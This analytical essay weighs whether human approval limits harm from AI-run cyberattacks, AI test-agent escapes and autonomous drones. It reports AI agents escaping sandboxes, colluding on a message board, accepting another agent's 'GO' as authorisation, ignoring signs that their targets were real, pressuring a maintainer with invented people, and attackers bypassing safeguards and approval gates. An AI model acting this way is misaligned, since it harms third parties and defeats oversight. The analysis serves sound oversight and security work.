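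A human in the loop can increase the harm of an automated attack. While agents still need expert help, attackers have their own reasons to keep a person involved, so requiring one would change little. Once agents no longer need that help, the requirement would slow attackers down somewhat, but they could have someone who knows nothing about hacking approve the agents' actions.

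## Did human approval restrain real attacks run by AI?

Some attackers have kept people in the loop although no rule required it. The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

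### What the operators decided

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the attacks. In its shorter announcement of the same title (2025), Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. Operators chose the targets, then decided whether Claude should go from studying a network to breaking in, whether it could use stolen passwords to reach further systems, and which data to take and keep.

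Claude worked by itself between the operators' decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, it found a weakness, then wrote and tested an exploit before an operator approved the break-in. In another, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account records, created a way to get back in later, and sorted the results by value. An operator then reviewed the findings and approved the final selection of data to take. Approval that late does little to protect the victim, because the attackers' software has already read the data.

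### How many attacks one person could approve

Anthropic reports Claude's working time and the operator's review time for both examples. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly the number of such tasks, or streams, that one person could run in parallel.

| Task | Claude's work | Operator's review | Streams per person, widest range | Streams per person if longer jobs take longer to review |
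|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6 to 120 | 24 to 30 |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6 to 72 | 18 to 24 |

In the first row, the AI works six times as long as the reviewer if one hour of work needs a ten-minute review, and 120 times as long if four hours need only two minutes. Long jobs probably take longer to review, which would narrow the range to between 18 and 30 times across the two tasks. If so, one person could have handled the approvals for most or all of the campaign's targets.

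This assumes the operator does nothing but review, never takes a break, and can switch from a bank in one country to a ministry in another without losing time. It also assumes requests arrive evenly spaced. If ten arrive at once, the last must wait for the other nine.

The calculation also leaves out a lot of human work. People had to pick the targets, build the system that directed Claude, get past Claude's safeguards and deal with failures. If their 10 to 20% share of the effort refers to working time, Claude worked only four to nine hours for each hour of human work. Anthropic doesn't define effort, and it can see only what happens in Claude, so it may have missed hours the operators spent elsewhere. The real number of streams per person was probably closer to six than to 120.

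Even so, the approvals took little time. If all 30 targets had needed six approvals of 20 minutes each, the reviews would have taken 60 hours, or about a week and a half of work for one person. The real total was probably much lower, since most of the intrusions failed.

The approvals hardly slowed the attack either, as long as an operator was available. In Anthropic's examples, the review added between 1% and 17% to the time Claude needed. The delay is much longer if Claude finishes just after the operator has gone to bed, but a group can avoid this by hiring a second shift.

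### Quality control for the attackers

Claude often overstated its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its work, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. When an operator threw out a useless password, the group wasted less time and had a better chance of getting in.

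The operators can't have checked much more than Claude's summaries. At the campaign's peak, Claude made several requests per second. At two per second, it would make 7,200 in an hour, and someone who spent ten minutes reviewing them would have less than a tenth of a second for each. But attackers have an easier job than most reviewers, because they can try a password to see if it works. Someone who wanted to protect the victim would have to find out what else the 7,200 requests had done, which they couldn't learn by trying the password.

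The operators chose about 30 organisations as targets, which limited who was harmed. An agent that picked its own victims might have attacked many more. However, this limit existed because the spies wanted particular secrets, and they could raise it by adding another target.

Anthropic's report doesn't mention any step that an operator refused in order to spare a victim, though such refusals might not show up in Claude's records. Spies do have reasons to hold back. For example, they may avoid crashing a server because the crash would alert its owner. This keeps the owner's server running, but it also gives the spies more time to copy what is on it.

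### Doubts about how autonomous the campaign was

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign, but cybersecurity critics are sceptical* reports that cybersecurity critics doubted the 80–90% figure. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that researchers thought the campaign Anthropic described still required significant human work. The figure seems to leave out most of the work of building the system around Claude, which may have been the hardest part.

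Outsiders can't easily check the figure because Anthropic's report contains no technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other investigators could look for. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second. The report advises security teams to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells AI.

Still, several requests per second is far too fast for a person at a keyboard. Anthropic also reports that Claude took in much more data than it wrote out, which fits software sorting through stolen files better than a chatbot giving advice. Anthropic never claimed that the campaign was fully autonomous, and it disclosed the false passwords and the human decisions in its own report. Other companies have since investigated attacks in which people and AI divided the work similarly, which makes Anthropic's account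 more believable.

The doubts don't make human approval look more protective. If people did half of the work instead of a tenth, they were more involved in the attack, and the intrusions still happened. But the group would then have needed more staff for each target, so a shortage of skilled people would have limited the campaign more than Anthropic's timings suggest.

### Attacks with more human involvement

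Anthropic contrasts GTG-1002 with an extortion case it identified in June 2025 and reported in August. The people in that case were "very much in the loop" and directed the operations themselves. The extortionists had many more chances to refuse a step than the spies did, but they wanted the thefts to succeed.

The breaches of Mexican government agencies that began in December 2025 also involved a lot of human direction. By mid-February, the attackers had compromised at least nine public bodies and stolen 195 million citizen records, according to findings by the security company Gambit Security reported in Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). They combined manual techniques with automation by Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that 1,088 human messages led to 5,317 AI commands in 34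 sessions, and that the AI ran about three quarters of all the commands on the agencies' systems.

That is one human message for every five AI commands, so someone was directing the attack throughout. If Gambit is right, this attack also took far more records than the more automated ones described below. The comparison is crude because the size of a theft depends mainly on what the victim stores, but it doesn't suggest that frequent human input limited the harm.

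Some details of the Mexican case are disputed. Hackread describes a lone hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who in 2026 let an AI agent look for targets and attack them unattended, and separately carried out attacks by hand. The agent compromised nothing, but in the manual attacks the attacker stole data from three organisations and gained control of 11 other systems.

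The agent and the person attacked different software, so this wasn't a fair test. Unit 42 also thinks the agent came close to succeeding and failed because its targets happened to have safer settings than many others. Still, the case is consistent with the hacking contests, in which a skilled person often made an attack more likely to succeed.

The unattended agent also accidentally put the attacker's whole working folder online, including logs and target lists, and Unit 42 found it there. An attacker who had to approve each command might have noticed the mistake, and Unit 42 might never have learned of the attacks.

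### Attacks with less

In July 2026, hackers attacked Taiwanese government agencies for about four days. The Israeli security company Dream, which recovered the attackers' files, described the attack as "near-autonomous". According to SecurityBrief Asia, up to eight AI agents worked at once, in 12 waves, and changed tactics without a person directing each step. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* reports that the agents mapped 21 linked government systems, broke into 85 accounts and stole over 2,500 staff records.

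Taiwan's digital ministry described an attack that combined manual operations with AI agents. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes the security researcher Cris Thomas as saying that "somebody had to choose who to attack". Dream itself thinks that such a system needs careful adjustment before it works. These accounts could all be true if people did most of their work before the four days began, as the builders of the contest machines had done.

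CyberScoop reports that the operation also spread beyond its first targets to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. It is unclear whether a person approved each new target. If the agents chose these targets alone, people had given up one of the few decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept.

Attackers who got into Thailand's finance ministry by June 2026 used an open-source AI agent that can wait for a person's approval before it runs a command, but they switched that feature off, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. The agent then explored the network and searched internal files by itself. The security company Hunt.io found that the attackers had compromised several of the ministry's systems, but saw no sign that they had taken data out.

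That small amount of known harm doesn't show that unsupervised agents are harmless, because the attackers seemed to be mapping the network for later operations and Hunt.io found their server while the intrusion was still going on. The case does show that a built-in approval gate gives little protection when the attacker controls the settings.

Investigators learned about the Taiwanese, Thai and Unit 42 cases from files the attackers had left exposed. Attackers who supervise their agents more carefully may leave fewer files behind, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the public record. Unattended attacks may therefore look more common and less competent than they are.

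Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wider range of attackers the company caught between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state spies to lone individuals. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

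The people in these cases did different jobs. A Russian espionage operator mostly stepped in to adjust the instructions for his automated workflows. A group in China targeted about 50 organisations. Its AI kept doing research and collecting data while the group's members were away, and they took over by hand in some of the intrusions. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

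Anthropic adds that criminals who give an AI such broad goals often don't understand the networks they are attacking. Even an operator who would rather not shut down a hospital might therefore approve a step that does.

### The rise in attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency believed the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. Their tools were easy to detect because they produced a lot of conspicuous activity, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

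The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning about campaigns that had targeted several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. That week the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". But according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the warning, *FBI* (2026), people still pick the targets and supervise the runs.

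Neither the British agency nor the FBI has published how many decisions people made in each attack, and the FBI gave no count of incidents. If people were choosing targets and supervising in most of the attacks, then attacks increased while humans were in or on the loop. The British agency's description helps explain the increase, because an attacker who can search thousands of systems with little effort doesn't need a new technique, and a person who only names targets and checks results can supervise many searches.

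### The AI company as a second check

GTG-1002 needed Anthropic's model, so Anthropic's staff, who didn't want the attack to succeed, could also stop at least part of it. Anthropic uses software to look for signs of misuse, and its investigators examine suspicious accounts and ban them. It banned 832 accounts for violating its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of attackers it caught is unknown because nobody knows how many it missed.

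Unlike the attackers' own approvals, an account ban can end an attack, and it prevents more damage the sooner it comes. After detecting GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It hasn't disclosed when the campaign started, so how long it ran before detection is unknown.

In Anthropic's examples, breaking in and then copying a database took 3 to 10 hours of AI work. At that speed, operators who kept an account for the whole ten days could have done both roughly 20 to 80 times in a row, if they found enough vulnerable targets. Anthropic also has evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. A ban would stop those teams from using Claude but would not remove them from the victims' networks.

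Other attackers kept access to Claude for longer, some by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model and charge the use to the customer's account. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Their requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, so banning an account would have cut off its owner as well as the attacker.

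The Mexican attack ran for about a month, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), and for longer according to Gambit's later report. *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, by the security writer Schneier, relays that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. Claude's initial warning was right, but it didn't stop a determined user, and no one at Anthropic had to give approval before Claude complied.

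Companies have had clearer successes. OpenAI's safeguards blocked requests from the attacker that Unit 42 investigated, and OpenAI disabled an account it linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Anthropic found that only one case of the misuse it reported in September 2026 involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. That case involved illicitly copying a model's abilities.

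These results are somewhat encouraging about limits on who can use a model, because such limits apply before an attack begins. But they are weaker evidence than they look, since Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds. The attacker in Unit 42's case also ran the unattended attacks on another model, which had few safeguards. OpenAI's refusals may have left the attacker with a worse tool, but they didn't end the campaign.

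Attackers can avoid these checks by running an open-weight model themselves, which leaves no account to ban. The hackers in Taiwan used open models, and Britain's cyber agency attributes the lower cost of attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models". Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) warns that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. If so, the accounts that companies ban will increasingly belong to less careful attackers.

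Similarly, withdrawing a free attack tool comes too late because people keep their copies. Artex, an open-source AI tool for security testing that both the British and American warnings mention, disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, but the removal didn't stop the tool from spreading.

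Potential victims can also require human approval. The FBI recommends that organisations have a person sign off on payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). A finance officer who has to approve a transfer doesn't want the thief to succeed and can phone the supposed recipient first. The officer also sees the amount before deciding, which limits the harm each approval can do. The harm from an operator's permission to break into a network has no such limit.

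## Do technical limits hold harm down better than step-by-step approval?

Software can limit the harm an AI agent does with a single permission to attack, for instance by restricting which computers it can reach. In the formula for total harm, N × h, such a limit lowers the number of harmful actions (N), the harm each one can do (h), or both. It works even if nobody reads the agent's requests.

### What each limit reduces

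Containment puts technical barriers around an agent so that a bad command can damage only what is inside them. A fixed list of permitted targets stops the agent from targeting any system that isn't on it. Both lower the harm per approval, as does a limit on area. The Pentagon's directive requires limits on area and time for autonomous weapons but sets no maximum for either.

Suppose a security tester's agent may touch only 40 listed computers, and restoring each one costs at most $5,000. The agent can do at most $200,000 of damage, however many actions it takes. The tester then adds a rate limit, so that the agent can change only two computers an hour. By itself, this limit only delays the damage, because the agent could still damage all 40 computers in 20 hours. But if the agent's permission also expires after eight hours, it can change only 16 computers, and the maximum damage falls to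 $80,000. If somebody notices a fault and stops the agent after one hour, the maximum is $10,000.

The example leaves out stolen data. One of the 40 computers might hold secrets worth far more than $5,000, and the agent could copy them in a moment. Limits on numbers and rates work best when the damage grows with each machine attacked, as it does with a worm.

Permissions can be limited automatically by scope as well as by time. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) defines an agent's authority as the set of acts it may perform within limits of time and scope. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may summarise a customer's open support tickets. That permission should not let the agent refund the customer's last order.

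Writing a limit into the agent's instructions is much weaker than enforcing it. In *Can Is Not May*, Celebi (2026) ran 7,427 trials with four AI models. Under social pressure, set-ups that relied on instructions alone let through 18.3% of unauthorised actions. Celebi, who works at the company Plaw, proposes a separate program that checks every action against fixed rules before the action runs. Flattery and urgency don't change what such a program allows, but it can't detect errors in its own rules.

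### Saving people for acts that nobody can undo

A company can also keep human approval but ask for it less often. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and stricter, changing permissions for high-stakes ones. In *Agentic Architecture*, an irreversible act always goes to a person, even if it seems unimportant. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) requires stricter authorisation for riskier changes, and approval from several people for the riskiest.

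This gives reviewers far more time for each action. The two reviewers in the invented company spend two minutes on each of 480 actions a day. If only ten of those actions are irreversible, they can spend 96 minutes on each, which is enough to phone the server's owner and test the backups. Ten requests a day are also less likely to tire them.

But the reviewers no longer see the other 470 actions, so someone has to sort the actions correctly in advance. That is hard because whether an action can be undone may depend on earlier steps, as with the old disk whose backups had expired. A rule that sorts actions by type would miss this unless it also tracked what the agent had already done.

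### Oktenli's proposal for permission outside the model

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, combined several of these limits in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that the Pentagon's directive demands human judgment but supplies no mechanism to ensure that anybody exercises it before a system acts. His design has three parts:

- **A check outside the AI model.** A separate mechanism, perhaps in hardware that the model doesn't control, decides whether an action may go ahead. Oktenli points to the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers persuaded Claude that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. Persuading the model wouldn't be enough to get past a separate check.
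- **A pause that ends in inaction.** Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a fixed time. If authorisation doesn't arrive, it aborts.
- **Freedom that depends on the target.** A system might collect more sensor data by itself, but a person must authorise a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. The system also turns to a person when it has less reason to trust its inputs.

For each proposed action, the system then acts, hands the decision to a human, holds or aborts. A hacking agent under these rules could map a test server freely, but a request to erase the server's database would lapse if the tester was at lunch.

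The pause is the most valuable part of the design. When a human is on the loop, a slow reviewer lets harm through, but under Oktenli's rule the operator only misses an opportunity. That matters in a war, but it rarely harms bystanders.

Oktenli is less convincing about harm from a series of steps that each look harmless. He recognises the problem and says each part of his design closes one gap in current oversight. But if an agent's freedom depends on the target, the agent would get the most freedom on each of hundreds of low-stakes steps. The last step may trigger a check, but only if its target is critical.

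Someone must also rate the targets correctly. The military's outdated data gave reviewers little reason to doubt that the school in Minab was a military site, and a system that took its ratings from the same data would have made the same mistake. Oktenli's article proposes a design but reports no tests of it.

### Guardrails for AI cyber operations

The US memorandum of August 2026 on private companies' cyber operations set up a programme in which approved companies hack foreign cybercrime groups under government control. It forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, but it doesn't exclude the use of AI agents. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposes eight guardrails in case companies use AI agents.

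| Guardrail | Effect on harm | Where it depends on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests on practice networks | Finds faults before they hurt outsiders | Someone judges whether the results are good enough |
| Certification by senior officials and political leaders, with notice to Congress | Can keep a bad system out of use | Entirely |
| Real-time monitoring | Shortens the time before anyone notices a fault | Someone must respond, unless the monitor can stop the agent |
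| Built-in ways to constrain an agent or shut it down | Can end harm that has begun | Trained operators must act in time |
| Tamper-proof logs | Help with repairs and with preventing a repeat | People must read them |
| A narrower set of targets | Reduces what an operation may attack | People choose the targets, but software could enforce the choice |
| Stronger penalties for companies | Give companies a reason to take care | Officials must enforce them |
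| Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits | Informs overseers afterwards | Someone must report, and someone must act on the report |

Only the narrower set of targets limits harm without further human action, and only if software enforces it. Narrowing the set matters here because the memorandum allows so many targets. If intelligence agencies can't clearly connect a criminal group to a foreign government, companies may treat the group as a permitted target.

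The list doesn't include an end date, a maximum number of actions, or a rule that an agent must stop if its operator doesn't answer. Officials could add these, since the reporting rule assumes that each operation has predefined limits. Oktenli's pause would be the most useful addition, because without it the guardrails depend on an operator noticing a problem and reacting faster than the agent works.

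### How containment failed at OpenAI

In January 2026, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* listed as an open problem how to guarantee that agents stay within their boundaries as they adapt and work together. That year, models from four AI companies broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, although all four companies had meant to keep the models away from the internet.

The break-in at Hugging Face began in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident (2026), the agents could use the network only to install software through an internal service. That service had flaws OpenAI didn't know about, and the restriction failed.

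OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The service crashed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again.

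Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team and the company's own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the intrusion a day later. The agents had also used accounts on four other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

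OpenAI had meant most of its test agents to work alone. But about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises a joint inquiry by the AI risk research groups Redwood Research and METR. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If agents can share passwords and finished tools, an estimate of what one contained agent can do is a poor guide to the total harm.

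### The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, built by the security company Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake, and neither company knew.

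| Model | Harm to real systems | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | It attacked after finding that it couldn't abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at one company | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | No, it kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
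| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it realised that the target was real |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic first blamed the incidents mostly on the faulty set-up. In September, after a longer investigation, it also blamed the models for being reckless and dismissing evidence that their targets were real. The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

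Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the affected AI companies about the incidents in late July, and that Google confirmed them on 18 September. Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real. Google said the break-ins caused no damage, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

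Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

### Would a person approving each step have stopped them?

The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Spending two minutes reviewing each action would take 587 hours, so five or six reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which a large company could afford.

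But nobody knew beforehand which runs would go wrong, so reviewers would have had to check the harmless ones too. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of its 141,006 runs. If each run had only 100 actions, reviewing them all would take one person about 235 years of full-time work. The 100 is an invented figure, and probably far too low for the runs that went wrong, which lasted 10 to 34 hours. Reviewers would also get used to approving attacks, because the exercise called for them.

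Most of the dangerous requests would have looked normal to someone who believed the targets were simulated. In Google's test and in the Opus 4.7 incident, the fictional company the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. A reviewer would have seen a request to break into the expected company and almost certainly approved it.

Other requests might have raised suspicion. Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for a phone number, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised from the lengths it went to that this was no longer just a test. A reviewer at OpenAI would surely have recognised the name Hugging Face. Step-by-step approval might have stopped some of these attacks, if the reviewers were still reading the requests by then.

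There are two reasons to doubt that they would have. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue, although at that point they were looking at OpenAI's own network rather than an attack on another company. Anthropic later ran a new AI monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it missed the problem because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. A person who already believed this and read the same reasoning could easily have made the same mistake.

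An approval gate also has to check who is giving the approval. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, because its task didn't cover real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Stack Overflow argues that a confirmation step is useless if the model can pass it just by writing suitable text.

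Human approval did stop an attack in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately left internet access open. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code anyway. The maintainer knew the project was real and wanted to protect it, whereas the testers weren't watching the agent's actions live. They shut down every run within an hour of their security system's alert on 28 July, but the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July.

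### What a combination adds

Containment and lists of permitted targets best protect outsiders from an agent's mistakes. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In one, a real company shared a name with the fictional target. A list allowing only the test's own machines, enforced outside the model, would have protected that company without anyone having to notice the shared name, as long as the list identified machines by something more reliable than a name.

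A technical barrier can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about seven months. A second barrier, like a second reviewer, helps most if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Irregular's mistakes exposed models from three AI companies to the internet, and a second barrier built on the same mistaken assumption would have failed too. OpenAI now restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations and enforces this at two separate layers.

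Automatic time limits reduce the harm from an agent that keeps trying. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack. A time limit might have ended some of these attempts before they turned into attacks, but it wouldn't have been enough by itself because agents could continue the work of others.

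Stopping by default limits the harm when reviewers are slow or absent. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds. When its new monitors raise a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an attack might continue for an hour in total. At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, that would allow about 160 actions instead of 17,600. These could still include a serious break-in, but the intruders would have much less time to spread.

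Technical limits can also make human approval more effective. If an agent's attempt to contact an unlisted computer stops the run and alerts a person, that person sees one unusual request instead of thousands of ordinary ones. People caught far more bad requests in experiments where they reviewed only a few requests and bad ones were common. The person would still need a way to find out whether the computer is real, such as asking its owner.

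Technical limits in an agent's software don't restrain attackers who control that software. The hackers who broke into Thailand's finance ministry switched off their agent's approval feature, and they could have deleted a list of permitted targets just as easily. Limits reduce intended harm only when someone who doesn't want the attack to succeed controls them. An AI company can restrict what an account may do, and a government can enforce a target list on its contractors. The owner of a network can divide it so that an intruder who gets into one part can't reach the rest, which limits the harm even if the attacker approves every step.

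## Can a human-approval rule survive when speed wins?

An army or company can adopt all these limits and still face an opponent who adopts none. Many people expect such competition to eliminate human approval. If two sides have similar weapons and only one waits for a person to approve each shot, that side shoots second, loses more often, and eventually drops the rule. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

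The argument assumes that waiting costs more than the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. In the earlier notation, reviewers who see n actions, of which a share b are bad, stop n × b × c of them. If each of those would have cost the reviewers' own side an amount L, and the side would gain G by not waiting, it benefits from dropping the approval gate only if

G > n × b × c × L

The reviewers in the invented company stop about 14 bad actions a day. If each would have cost the company $1,000, the approval gate is worth about $14,000 a day, and the company should keep it unless the delay and the reviewers' wages cost more. An intruder whose agent does the same damage to somebody else's computers saves nothing from one. Armies are in between, because they suffer when they shoot down their own planes but much less when they kill foreign civilians.

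### Seconds, hours and months

Missile defence is the strongest case for dropping human approval of each shot. Suppose a missile flies toward a ship at 300 metres per second, five metres above the sea. If the ship's radar is 20 metres up, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away, which leaves roughly 90 seconds before impact. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer spends ten seconds on each, they approve the last shot when the missiles are less than four kilometres away.

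A crew can instead switch the defences to automatic and watch them. A person still decides when to switch, and should avoid doing so when many friendly planes are flying nearby, as they were around the Patriot crews in Iraq.

Speed matters much less in long espionage operations. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying security clearance files. If such an operation lasts three months and stops six times for approval, each time waiting eight hours for a sleeping operator, the delays total 48 hours, or about 2% of the operation. Spies may drop the approvals to reduce staffing, but they have little need to drop them for speed.

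Planned strikes on buildings leave time for human review. The school in Minab would still have been there after someone compared old and new satellite images. An army that wants to hit a thousand buildings a day needs many reviews, but it can add analysts. The argument for speed is stronger for a mobile missile launcher, which may leave before a review is over. Commanders who cite speed to justify hurried approval of fixed targets are using an argument that applies to missile defence.

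### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main threat to human control of drones has been jamming rather than slow decisions by pilots. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that the pilot sends commands on one radio channel and receives video on another. A jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the same frequencies, so the commands don't reach the drone, and it crashes or, if it can, flies home.

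To keep pilots connected, both armies began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. But according to the US Army War College's War Room (2025), countermeasures to the cables were in development by October 2025, and the next phase was AI that could find and strike targets with minimal human involvement.

A less drastic solution is to let the drone fly only the last part of the route by itself. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot steers it toward a car and selects the car on a screen. Once the drone locks on, the pilot lets go of the control stick and the drone flies the rest of the way, up to 500 metres, by itself. The head of the test team says such drones are hard to jam and that humans select the target.

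AI-guided drones were rare until recently. Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By July 2026, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous attack drones "pummeling Russian supply lines".

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. An army that insisted on having a person steer every drone to impact would need three to four times as many drones for the same number of hits, which few armies at war would accept.

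But this gain comes from automating the flight, and a person can still choose the target. The main loss of control is that nobody can call off the attack after the link fails. At 100 kilometres per hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a bystander to walk up to the car.

Human control over target choice is at much greater risk if jamming starts before the pilot can see the target. If the drone can lock on from 500 metres but loses its link three kilometres out, the pilot has to give up the attack or let the drone choose. Better AI can help keep the decision with pilots by letting them select a target earlier. CSIS reports that target recognition now works from about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. But a stronger jammer can cancel that improvement, and the head of the company that makes the Lupynis told NPR that this kind of technology can also choose targets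 autonomously.

### The first reported deaths

In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Nover that "killer robots" weren't yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). That June the Institute for the Study of War (2025) wrote that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

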